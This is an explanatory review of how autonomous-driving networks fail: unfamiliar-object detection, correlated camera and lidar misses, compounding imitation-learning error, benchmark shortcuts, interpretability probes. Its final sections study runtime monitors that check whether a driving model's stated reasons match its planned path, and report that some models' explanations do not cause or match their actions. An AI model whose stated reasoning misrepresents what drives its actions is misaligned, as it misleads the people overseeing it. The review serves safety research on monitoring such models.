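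Fishyscapes, a benchmark that Hermann Blum and colleagues introduced in 2019, tests how well networks can mark the pixels that belong to unfamiliar objects in street photographs. Some of the objects are pasted into the pictures, while others are real objects that people had placed on the road.

In *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) built a similar test for lidar. They recorded 70 drives past objects such as a chair, a computer monitor and a surfboard, after checking that nothing similar appeared in the training data. They kept 51 of the drives for the final test and compared five methods.

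The best method, three networks trained separately, had an average precision of 5.2%, compared with 0.95% for using the highest raw score from a single network. To catch 95% of the points on unfamiliar objects, the three networks would also have to flag 58% of the ordinary points. A scan has around 100,000 points, of which a few dozen belong to an unfamiliar object, so a car could not drive if it braked for every flagged point.

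The same method appears to do reasonably well on a less strict measure. If we pick one unfamiliar point and one ordinary point at random, the three networks give the unfamiliar point the higher score 87% of the time. That figure doesn't account for how vastly ordinary points outnumber unfamiliar ones.

In one scan, a network labelled a chair on the road "other vehicle" with high certainty. Its out-of-distribution score could not reveal the mistake because it was calculated from the same confident output as the label. Comparing several networks can reveal such mistakes only when the networks disagree, and networks trained on the same data may all make the same confident error. Some monitors use a network's internal activity instead of its final scores.

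Labelling the chair as a vehicle might do little harm, because a car should stop for either. Labelling it as part of the road would be much worse, but the test counts both errors as failures.

Teaching a network to recognise the unfamiliar can also have side effects. In one comparison from *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (2026), the new method outlined trucks much better than a standard network did, but the score for traffic signs fell from 45.8 to 11.9.

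### Do cameras and lidar fail independently?

Developers often rely on a second sensor to catch what the first one misses. If a camera system and a lidar system each miss 1% of pedestrians, and their errors are independent, both will miss only 0.01%. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) uses approximate independence to reduce the test driving needed. It acknowledges that fog affects both cameras and lidar, but argues that they make different mistakes, since the camera may miss a real object while the lidar may report one that isn't there. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) recommends keeping the sensing systems separate, so that the car can keep driving with one if mud covers the other's lens.

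Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, provide data that can test this assumption. They ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on nuScenes and recorded which of them found each of 187,544 objects. The camera detector missed 53.6% of the objects, the lidar detector missed 39.8%, and both missed 31.2%. If their errors were independent, both would have missed 21.3%.

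Distance explains some of the gap, since faraway objects are hard for both. But it remains when the objects are grouped by distance:

| Distance | Camera missed | Lidar missed | Both, if independent | Both, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |

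A parked van hides a pedestrian from both sensors, and a small object gives both little data. Some of the cases where both missed an object may also come from errors in the reference labels. The miss rates are probably far higher than a commercial system's, partly because Cao and colleagues also counted badly placed bounding boxes as misses.

Shared errors matter even more when failures are rare. If two systems each fail with probability p and their failures have a correlation of ρ, then

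P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

In the nearest group, the correlation is only about 0.16. If it stayed the same for two systems that each missed 1% of objects, 0.17% of objects would be missed by both, 17 times as many as if their misses were independent. A correlation this small could easily go unnoticed in testing.

Using different networks doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, found that the errors of image classifiers had a correlation of nearly 0.6 even when the networks differed in design and training data. Giving the networks different views of an object lowered the correlation, but they still performed worse than they would have if their errors were independent. The experiments used simple images such as handwritten digits, so the exact figures may not apply to driving.

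Detectors that combine cameras and lidar in one network can also depend heavily on one of them. The main detector in *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) has a mean average precision of 67% with both sensors and 64% with lidar alone. With cameras alone, the best system in the comparison reaches only 35%. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, losing some camera images or some lidar echoes had little effect on the scores, but losing both at once reduced them substantially. Snow also degrades both sensors. *MambaFusion* (2026) beat an earlier combined detector by an average of 8.4 points when the camera images were noisy, but scored 1.9 points lower than that detector in snow.

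Two working sensors can also fail together if they are misaligned. If heat or vibration turns the camera by 1 degree relative to the lidar, the positions they give for a pedestrian 25 metres away will differ by 0.4 metres. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, list such misalignment alongside hardware faults, software faults, weather and combinations of these. They provide 94 routines for adding the symptoms of these problems to recorded camera, lidar and radar data. They also warn that a detector can compensate for a faulty sensor without identifying it, so a car could keep driving well on its remaining sensors without anyone knowing that it has lost its backup.

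## What do failures of sequence models teach about driving over time?

The tests with fog and unfamiliar objects mostly scored a network on one image or one lidar scan at a time. A driving model, like the phone keyboard, is a sequence model, so its mistakes carry forward. It may choose an action ten times a second, and if it steers slightly too far to the right, it must choose its next action from that position.

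Researchers can study the problem more cheaply in language models. During training, a language model predicts the next word in sentences that people wrote. In use, it continues from its own words, including any wrong ones. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora et al., 2022) found that this mismatch makes errors accumulate, and that perplexity, the usual measure of next-word prediction, doesn't capture this accumulation.

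Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave language models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. Most models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best model in one comparison had less than a 50% chance of reaching the fifteenth step without a mistake. The researchers then edited the record of the models' earlier answers to make a chosen share of them wrong. The more wrong answers the record contained, the less accurate the models were at step 100. Larger models were more accurate than smaller ones when given a long, correct record, but errors in the record still reduced their accuracy. Models trained to reason before answering stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because they didn't refer back to those answers.

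A driving model can't ignore its earlier mistakes in the same way, because they change the car's position. If the car has drifted half a metre towards the kerb, the model has to steer it back.

### How a small error rate can become a large cost

Many driving models learn by imitation, training on recordings of an expert driver to choose the same actions. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) analyzes how badly such a model can perform. Suppose the model disagrees with the expert at a fraction ε of the moments in recorded drives. A drive lasts T steps, and each step receives a penalty between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible).

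In the worst case, the first error takes the car into a situation unlike anything in the recordings, and the model never recovers. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short version of the argument. The chance that the first error comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and it spoils that step and all the later ones, T − t + 1 in total. The expected cost is therefore

Σ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) × (T − t + 1) ≤ ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

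which grows with the square of T. If J(π) is the expected total cost when the model drives and J(π*) the cost when the expert drives, the formal bound is

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + εT²

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a much better bound for a model that also has a low error rate in the situations it reaches by itself. The bound holds if one wrong move by the model adds at most u to the total cost when the expert then takes over.

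To see why this helps, imagine that the model drives the first part of a trip and the expert drives the rest. Moving the handover one step later changes the cost only if the two would act differently at that step. On average this happens with probability ε, and it costs at most u. Getting from a trip driven entirely by the expert to one driven entirely by the model takes T such moves, so

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uεT

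If ε = 0.001 and T = 200, which is 20 seconds at ten decisions a second, εT² is 40 and εT is 0.2, ignoring constants. The exact sum for the worst case is about 19, because the drive is fine until the first error. If the expert needs ten steps to recover from a mistake, u could be about 10, which raises the second bound to 2. If the mistake puts the car in a ditch, u is close to 200 and the two bounds are nearly equal.

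In their later work with Gordon, Ross and Bagnell also introduced DAgger, a training method that aims to meet the first condition. A partly trained model drives, and an expert marks the right action for each situation it reaches. The developers add these examples to the training data and retrain the model, repeating the process many times. The method worked well in a racing game, but on a public road the partly trained model's mistakes could endanger other people.

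### What the bound doesn't predict

The εT² term is an upper bound, so it can't be used to predict how often a particular car will crash. At ten decisions a second, a model with an error rate of 0.001 would make a mistake about every 100 seconds. If it could never recover, it would rarely finish a trip across town. In practice, a slight steering error on a straight road is usually easy to correct, but a failure to brake for a pedestrian may not be, and the bound counts each as one disagreement.

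It may also be too pessimistic about long drives. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that, for a given number of recorded drives, the performance gap between the imitator and the expert can grow in proportion to T rather than T², even without expert corrections. Their result requires a training loss that penalises the model for giving the expert's action a low probability. It also assumes that the model uses the same weights at every step, as driving networks generally do, that some setting of those weights reproduces the expert exactly, and that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. Human drivers' choices vary, and Foster and colleagues show that quadratic growth can then return.

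A model can match an expert's choice of word exactly, but it will almost never match a steering angle to the last decimal place, so counting disagreements makes little sense for steering. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that for continuous actions like this, the error during driving can be exponentially larger in T, the number of time steps, than the error on the expert's recordings, even in a system that naturally damps small disturbances.

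Their proof uses specially constructed systems and applies to models whose output varies smoothly and, apart from simple noise, has no randomness. In their simulations, models accumulated less error if they committed to several actions at once or could choose among quite different actions. They also proved that ordinary imitation works well if the recordings cover a wide enough range of situations. Recordings of careful drivers staying in the middle of the lane offer little of that variety.

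### Learning to brake because the brake light is on

A model can also learn the wrong reason for an expert's action, relying on something that accompanies the action instead of what caused it. This is called causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera that can see a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking almost perfectly. A model could learn to brake when the light is on and score well on new recordings, but never brake on the road, because the light comes on only after the brake is pressed.

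"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" tested simple control tasks and Atari games, with the player's previous action added to the input. In Pong, the model with this extra information predicted the expert's moves better on new recordings but played worse. For driving, the paper reports another team's results from *Grand Theft Auto V*. A model that received the car's past positions predicted the recorded driving better than one that didn't, but when it drove, it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

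*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin et al., 2020) calls a common form of this the copycat problem. Suppose a recording has 200 steps, and the driver waits at a red light for the first 100 and then pulls away. A model that always repeats the driver's previous action gets 199 steps right, or 99.5%. In control of the car, the model repeats its own previous action instead, so it never pulls away when the light turns green and gets the last 100 steps wrong.

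They tested this on simulated robots and, a year later, on driving in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2021, *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*). The table shows how many test drives in dense traffic the models completed.

| What the model learned from | Told its own speed | Not told its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Latest image only | 42.7% | 9.2% |
| Recent images as well | 33.0% | 25.7% |
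| Recent images, with DAgger | 35.2% | 28.3% |
| Recent images, with extra weight on changes of action | 43.4% | 36.8% |

Adding earlier images made the driving worse when the model already received its speed as an input. Without that input, the model needed the earlier images, and they helped despite the copying. To find the moments that deserved extra weight, the researchers trained a small network to predict each action from the earlier actions alone. Where that prediction failed, the driver had probably responded to something on the road.

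DAgger gained only about two points from 120,000 expert corrections, which is surprising given the theory. One likely reason is that the original recordings already included deliberate disturbances and the expert's recoveries from them.

Collecting more of the same data may not fix these failures. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) found that cars in the CARLA simulator sometimes stopped and never moved again, and that this became more common as the training data grew. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) describes the opposite, more dangerous failure, in which a copycat model approaching a pedestrian keeps repeating its previous action of driving on, and brakes late or not at all.

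These experiments are several years old, but the problem remains. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls it a "standing hazard" of imitation learning. Researchers have found fixes for particular cases, but nobody has shown that a fix for one case works on another. They also disagree about whether the problem comes from causal confusion or simply from the shift between the situations the expert encountered and those the model encounters.

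### Predicting the driver without looking at the road

A planner can pass a fog test by extending the current motion of the ego vehicle (the car it is meant to drive), and this shortcut works on recorded drives in general. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) built a small network that received the car's speed and past path but no camera or lidar data. On nuScenes, it performed about as well as planners that used these sensors, and cut the average error by about 20%.

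One objection is that the past path came from a human driver, so it could reveal what that driver was about to do. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed the past path from the input. Their network, Ego-MLP, received only the car's speed, acceleration and rotation, plus a command such as "turn left". They compared it with two well-known end-to-end models, UniAD and VAD. They measured error as the distance between the planned and recorded positions, averaged over one, two and three seconds ahead.

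| Planner | Average error | Plans that hit an obstacle | Plans that cross a kerb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD, cameras and ego motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| UniAD, cameras only | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| VAD, cameras and ego motion | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD, cameras only | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |

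About 74% of the nuScenes data shows the car driving straight ahead, where its current motion is a good guide to the next three seconds. The average error also hides rare emergencies. If a driver brakes at 3.6 m/s² for a pedestrian, a planner that continues at the old speed will be wrong by 16 metres after three seconds. If this happens in one scene in 1,000, it adds less than 2 centimetres to the average error at three seconds.

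Li and colleagues also gave VAD blank images. It could no longer detect anything, but its plans hardly changed. When they instead set the car's speed input to 100 metres per second, VAD planned wildly impractical paths. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) points out that such tests leave open whether the network fails to register a hazard or registers it without using it to plan.

The cameras did help somewhat, since UniAD's plans crossed kerbs about half as often as Ego-MLP's. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) argues that tests on recorded data are still worthwhile if developers choose the scenes and measures well. That seems right, and an easy first step would be to report results separately for scenes in which the driver braked or turned.

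*Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on a newer vision-language-action model. Removing the images raised the model's error on nuScenes by only 7.1%, from 0.311 to 0.333 metres. In simulated emergencies, where the car's actions affected what happened next, removing them cut the safety score by 14.6%. When a stationary vehicle blocked the road in one of these emergencies, the model slowed down with images but drove on without them.

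The simulated result is less clear than it looks because the model collided in 77% of the emergencies even with normal images, which left little room for its driving to get worse. Shuffling blocks of the encoded image also improved its safety score by 8%, which suggests that some of the differences are noise.

### How NAVSIM and Bench2Drive score a drive

A test on recorded data is an open-loop test, because the model's output has no effect on what comes next. It needs few resources and gives the same result every time, whereas a closed-loop test usually requires a simulator. NAVSIM is a prominent open-loop benchmark, and Bench2Drive is a prominent closed-loop one. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares results from the two.

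NAVSIM takes real recordings, asks for a four-second plan and works out where that plan would take the car. Other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. The basic score is

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

NC is 0 if the car causes a collision and DAC is 0 if it leaves the drivable area, and either failure makes the whole score 0. The other terms reward a safe time to collision (TTC), comfort (C) and progress along the route (EP). A plan that makes no progress but otherwise scores perfectly gets 7/12, or 58%.

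Bench2Drive runs a model on 220 short routes in CARLA, where other road users react to it. The driving score for a route is the percentage completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, 0.7 for running a red light. A car that hits a pedestrian and completes the route scores 50, so a model can have a good average score despite driving dangerously on some routes. The stricter success rate counts only routes completed without an infraction.

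These are five of the results that Wang and colleagues collected in May 2026:

| Model | NAVSIM score | Bench2Drive driving score | Bench2Drive success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 45.8 | 16% |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 76.2 | 50% |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 66.8 | 42% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 89.2 | 70% |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 83.0 | 60% |

Even the best success rate in the whole collection was only 71%.

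### Does one predict the other?

The older open-loop measure, distance from the recorded path, predicts closed-loop driving poorly. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 between this distance and the driving score across seven models, where −1 would mean that a smaller distance always went with a higher score. The standard formula gives about −0.14 for their seven pairs of figures. Both values are far too weak to establish a relationship.

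The NAVSIM score did much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 for eight models. But with so few models, the plausible range is roughly 0.5 to 0.98. The models also differ in their sensors, network designs and training data, and the same model's driving score can vary by about 5 points between runs. Wang and colleagues cite work by Waymo showing that open-loop error has a regular relationship with closed-loop failures within one family of models, but that this relationship doesn't hold across different designs. Open-loop scores may therefore be more useful to a developer comparing versions of one model than to someone comparing different models on a leaderboard.

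Among the parts of the NAVSIM score, progress correlated most strongly with the driving score (0.83), and avoiding collisions correlated much less strongly (0.45). But all eight models scored between 97.8 and 99.5 for avoiding collisions on NAVSIM, which left little variation to correlate with the driving score, so the weaker correlation doesn't mean that collisions are unimportant.

SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight but came fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute the fifth place to Bench2Drive's penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful, because they also say that slow driving is reported separately under the scoring rules used for these results.

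Closed-loop scores also have problems. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found that Bench2Drive's standard controller, which turns a model's planned path into steering, sometimes steers towards the next point on the route instead of following the path. In some scenarios it did so in more than half of all frames. This hides the accumulating errors that the test is supposed to reveal.

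They turned this behaviour off and repeated the test on a ten-route subset. UniAD's driving score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, and it no longer completed any route without an infraction. VAD's score stayed at about 52. For comparison, a program that followed the route at a constant 5 metres per second without using sensors scored 48.6. Ten routes are too few to rank similar models, but UniAD's loss of 34 points is too large to be ordinary variation.

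Aghajanzadeh and colleagues also found that Bench2Drive's comfort score had a correlation of 0.97 with the time a car spent standing still. A stuck car brakes and swerves very little.

NAVSIM results also suggest that some newer models need ego motion less than the nuScenes planners did. *GWMDriveVLA* trained a vision-language-action model without ego motion, and the model's score fell by only 0.6 points from 86.8. This doesn't rule out the shortcut, because a model that performs well when trained without an input can still rely on it heavily when it is available.

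### When the car predicts other people wrongly

The car also has to predict where everyone else will go. Researchers usually score these predictions by average displacement error, the mean distance between an object's predicted and actual positions:

ADE = (1/T) × Σ |predicted position at step t − actual position at step t|

Final displacement error uses only the last step. Both metrics have the same weakness as the nuScenes planning score. Most vehicles keep roughly the same speed and direction, so a predictor can score well on average while failing on the few that turn across the car's path.

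Some situations have several possible futures. Suppose a pedestrian is standing at the kerb, with a 90% chance of waiting and a 10% chance of crossing at 1.4 metres per second. In three seconds she will have moved either 0 or 4.2 metres. If a network has to give one answer and training penalises squared error, its best answer is 0.42 metres, which matches neither outcome. The planner then treats her as staying near the kerb and doesn't account for the 10% chance that she crosses.

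Many predictors therefore give several paths with a probability for each. Scoring only the path closest to what happened can miss failures, because a predictor can score well even if it gives that path a probability so low that the planner ignores it. An analyst should also check that the probabilities are calibrated.

The same choice arises for the car's own path, which could go either side of an obstacle. In *GWMDriveVLA*, replacing a component that generates varied paths with one that gives a single answer lowered performance by 5.9 points. Choosing from a fixed menu of actions instead lowered it by 13.5 points, so allowing several answers is evidently not enough by itself.

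A prediction can also be wrong because it leaves out how the car's own actions affect other drivers. If the car pulls out in front of a van, the van's driver will probably brake. A recording in which the car stayed in its lane doesn't include that reaction. In NAVSIM, the van follows its recorded path, so a manoeuvre that would force its driver to brake hard may look safe. Wang and colleagues add that replayed traffic makes excessive caution look better than it is, because a model that keeps away from everyone never has to find a gap in traffic that reacts to it.

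Sometimes the predictor works properly but receives bad input, as when Uber's software in Tempe discarded Elaine Herzberg's tracking history. In a modular system, an engineer can test for this by giving the predictor the correct track. If the prediction is then right, the fault is in detection or tracking.

### Which tests carry over from text to driving

Sinha and colleagues tested language models by inserting wrong answers. The direct equivalent for driving is to start the car half a metre off centre or pointing slightly towards the kerb, and measure whether it returns to its lane or drifts further. NAVSIM's second version includes disturbed starting positions, as Aghajanzadeh and colleagues note, but the model produces only one plan from each, so the test can't show whether errors accumulate as the model keeps driving.

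Testers can also remove or scramble the input. *EgoDyn-Bench* (2026) tests models on the car's own motion after removing the images, replacing the video with one still image, or shuffling the frames. If shuffling makes no difference, the model isn't using the order of events, which it needs to tell an approaching car from a departing one. In the same benchmark, some models could reason about motion given as numbers but not when they had to infer it from video.

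A test for copycat behaviour needs only a log of actions. In 2021, Wen and colleagues trained a small network to predict a driver's next action from the previous ones. In CARLA, its error was 0.016 for the expert and 0.010 for the model that used recent images, so the model's driving was more repetitive than the expert's. Giving changes of action extra weight in the model's training raised the error to 0.012. A low error suggests copycat behaviour but doesn't prove it, because smooth driving is also predictable. The comparison also has to use similar roads and traffic.

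Deleting the history works better for text than for driving. Sinha and colleagues reduced the effect of earlier mistakes by removing old answers from the record, which did the language models little harm because the task didn't depend on those answers. A driving model without earlier images can't copy its past actions as easily, but it may also lose its only evidence of how fast things are moving. In the CARLA experiment, dropping the earlier images helped only when the model was given its own speed.

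## Can a network's internal activity explain or predict a driving failure?

To see what happened inside a driving model's network, developers can record its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, while the car is driving. Removing or shuffling the model's images shows only whether the model depends on them.

Engineers might examine a network's internal activity to explain a driving failure or to predict one. Explaining an error after a crash means finding the part of the computation that caused it. During a drive, a runtime monitor (a separate check that warns when the main system may be failing) only has to predict the error, so it can use any signal that tends to come before failures, even one that doesn't cause them. But the warning has to come early enough to help, and false alarms have to be rare enough for the car to keep driving.

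### What the tools compute

An attribution map colours a camera image according to how much each part of it contributed to an output, such as the score a planner gave to one path. The same calculation works for activations inside the network. A common version multiplies the slope of the output f by the distance of an activation zᵢ from its average:

attribution = (∂f/∂zᵢ) × (zᵢ − average zᵢ)

Suppose that raising an activation by 1 would lower the score for driving on by 0.3, and that in this scene the activation is 1.5 above its average. Its attribution is then 1.5 × −0.3 = −0.45. This estimate of the activation's effect can be wrong because it assumes a linear relationship, and networks aren't linear.

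A linear probe is a small linear model that researchers train on a driving network's activations while leaving the network unchanged. To test whether a layer contains information about where another car is going, they record the layer's activations x and fit weights w and b so that w·x + b predicts the car's later position. If this works on new drives, the layer contains the information in an easily extracted form, though the planner may not use it.

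A sparse autoencoder is useful because a single activation often responds to several unrelated things. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations x from a few entries, called features, in another list z:

x ≈ Dz, with at most k entries of z above zero

D is a table of learned directions, one for each feature. Researchers name a feature by looking at the scenes that activate it most strongly. These scenes might all show a car close ahead, for example.

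None of these results proves that a signal caused the car's action. Engineers can test for causation by changing the activation, rerunning the rest of the network and checking whether the plan changes. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) found that attribution maps can also mislead. A feature that represents lighting or weather has no particular location in the image, and in one planner the network's own structure produced high attribution in the centre of the image.

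### Predictions that form too late

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) used linear probes to test whether driving models predict the movements of other vehicles. They trained one model by imitation and another by trial and error in simulation, using scenes from Waymo's public motion data. They also examined SMART, which predicts the paths of many vehicles at once. Their probes predicted which square of an 8 × 8 grid a nearby vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later.

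Probes trained on the networks' activations did better than probes trained on the raw inputs, so the networks had computed something about the other vehicles. In near-collisions, however, the prediction for the dangerous vehicle often formed too late to help with planning. Removing random vehicles from the scene should have made driving easier, but when Jeon and colleagues did this, the driving got worse, evidently because the models had come to rely partly on irrelevant vehicles.

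The researchers then altered the activations so that the prediction for the other vehicle became correct. The plan for the ego vehicle also improved, which is much better evidence of causation than a successful probe. But they used another probe to extract that plan from the altered activations, so the experiment doesn't show that the car would have avoided a crash.

### Switching features off

Motzkus and Bernhard changed which path a planner chose. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 256 features on the activations of GTRS, which gives many possible paths separate scores for progress, collisions, obeying traffic lights and so on. Features that responded to a car ahead also affected the traffic-light score, probably because cars close in front are often waiting at a light. A planner that relies on this correlation could do worse when it is first in the queue.

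Three other features seemed to harm several scores at once. Motzkus and Bernhard set these features to zero in every scene and tested the planner on the NAVSIM benchmark.

| NAVSIM measure | All features on | Three features off |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying in the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

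The original planner, without the autoencoder, scored 0.524, so the real gain is 0.069. The larger figure of 0.097 is measured against the planner with the autoencoder, which loses a little information. The altered planner is also more cautious, and NAVSIM's replayed traffic makes caution look better than it is. Motzkus and Bernhard chose the three features for their effect on the scores and didn't establish what they represent, so they may have repaired an error without explaining it.

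The most practical finding came from a simpler test on another planner, iPad. Removing the rear camera's images didn't change iPad's activations at all. A developer relying on that camera for lane changes would want to know this.

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) tested how well a feature's name describes what the feature does in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*. They trained a planner that uses a single front camera on 250,000 samples from Waymo's end-to-end driving data. Groups of its features matched the instruction to turn left, turn right or go straight with 98.3% accuracy, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the planner receives that instruction as an input.

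In a harder test, Gagvani and colleagues edited pictures by turning green lights red or adding stop signs or pedestrians, and recorded which of the network's features responded. They then amplified each of those features directly and measured the change in braking. Braking changed in the expected direction in 61% of cases, compared with about half by chance. The correlation between a feature's response to the picture and its effect on braking was 0.172, so the response accounted for only about 3% of the variation in the effect. An engineer who found an active "red light" feature in a crash log therefore couldn't assume that it controlled the brakes.

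Explaining a plan by pointing to a single object may be no more reliable. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) removed 3,062 objects, one at a time, from 210 nuScenes images and measured how far each removal shifted the path planned by Alpamayo 1, an NVIDIA vision-language-action model. The average shift was 0.66 metres for a bus, 0.48 for a traffic light and 0.35 for a car. When they ranked the objects in each scene by influence and repeated the test with different random seeds, only 5.7% kept the same rank and about 40% of the objects in the top three stayed there, so much of the measured influence may be random variation. The model also received only a single still image from one camera, which is not its usual input.

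Alpamayo 1 has a language model that passes its results to a separate path generator. In about 17% of cases, removing an object had a below-median effect on the activations at the point where the two connect but an above-median effect on the path's accuracy. If the two effects were unrelated, this would happen in 25% of cases, so the activations there do provide some information about effects on accuracy. However, a monitor that reads only those activations would still miss many changes that affect the path's accuracy.

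### Do the stated reasons match the driving?

A vision-language-action model can write an explanation of its driving, so no probe is needed to get one. But *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, points out that some of these models compute the text and the path from the same visual features, without using the text to choose the path. In those models, the stated reason can't have caused the action. This design saves time, because writing out a long chain of reasoning is too slow for traffic.

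Other models do feed the text into the path generator. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four models by replacing their stated reasons with altered ones, such as "nudge right" for "nudge left". Because any change of wording can shift the path slightly, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

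effect = shift after the alteration − shift after a paraphrase

The table gives the average effect on the path in metres. For comparison, the last column shows how far the path moved with the cameras blanked.

| Model | Reason deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.37 |
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
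| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

For AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of text mattered more than its meaning. Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning, but the largest effect was only 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. The AutoVLA and ORION figures come from nuScenes scenes, and the Alpamayo figures come from an NVIDIA dataset.

Researchers disagree about whether Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning affects its driving. In *CausalDriveBench* (2026), the model produced nearly identical paths for the same scene whether the inserted reasons called for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration, as long as it had either images or its own past motion. *VLADriveBench*, another 2026 benchmark, tested the model in the CARLA simulator and concluded that its reasoning does shape its actions. The measurements from Manalu and colleagues fall in between. The 0.6-metre shift is small compared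 with the effect of the cameras, but it could determine whether a car clears a parked van.

Manalu and colleagues also erased the object that a model had named in its reason, such as a stopped truck, and ran the model again. The new reasons no longer mentioned the missing object, which is encouraging, but the new paths sometimes contradicted them.

*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) compared each model's stated direction with the side on which its path ended in unedited scenes. The two matched in 187 of 202 nuScenes scenes for AutoVLA, but in only 71 of 155 for Alpamayo 1.5, which is no better than chance. The Alpamayo 1.5 figure probably understates the agreement, because a bend in the road can also determine the side on which a path ends. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5's stated decision was to nudge left around a bin. Its path ended 6.6 metres to the right of the car's original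 heading because the road curved right, but within the lane the car moved from 0.96 metres right of centre to 0.54 metres left of it.

Yu and colleagues collected 150 pairs of reasons and paths from Alpamayo 1.5 in simulations built from real drives, and judged by hand, with the lane in view, whether the reasons matched the paths. Only 100 of the reasons were accurate about the scene, safe to follow and logical. Most of the rest cited something that wasn't there or that the cameras couldn't confirm. Of the 100 sound reasons, 74 matched the path. Seven of the 26 paths that didn't match were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that did.

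A mismatch between the driving model's stated reason and its planned path is a useful warning sign, and Yu and colleagues built a runtime monitor to detect it. The monitor gives another language model the reason and the path, measured from the centre of the lane, and asks it to score how well they agree. The best version, which used Claude Opus 5.5, found 21 of the 26 mismatches and wrongly flagged 4 of the 74 matches. It also flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe paths, but wrongly flagged 18 of the 91 safe ones. The samples are small, one person labelled most of the data, and the monitor requires someone to screen out unsound reasons first.

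Speed is another obstacle. Alpamayo 1.5 makes a new plan every 0.1 seconds, and a typical language model in these tests took 3.75 seconds to check one. A faster model that outputs only probabilities took about 0.1 seconds, but it wrongly flagged 22 of the 74 matches.

A monitor that watches a model's stated reasons can work even if those reasons don't cause the model's actions. Yu and colleagues cite an experiment in which disturbing the sensors of Alpamayo-R1 shifted its path 5.3 times as far when the stated reason changed as when it didn't. The disturbance may have changed the reason and the path independently, but a changed reason would still be a good warning that the path had shifted.

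A model's stated reasons don't necessarily match its decisions better as its driving improves. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) used human judges to compare Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues report that the paths often improved while the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. They try to correct this by training a planner on about 100,000 scenes with an extra reward for reasoning that matches its decisions.

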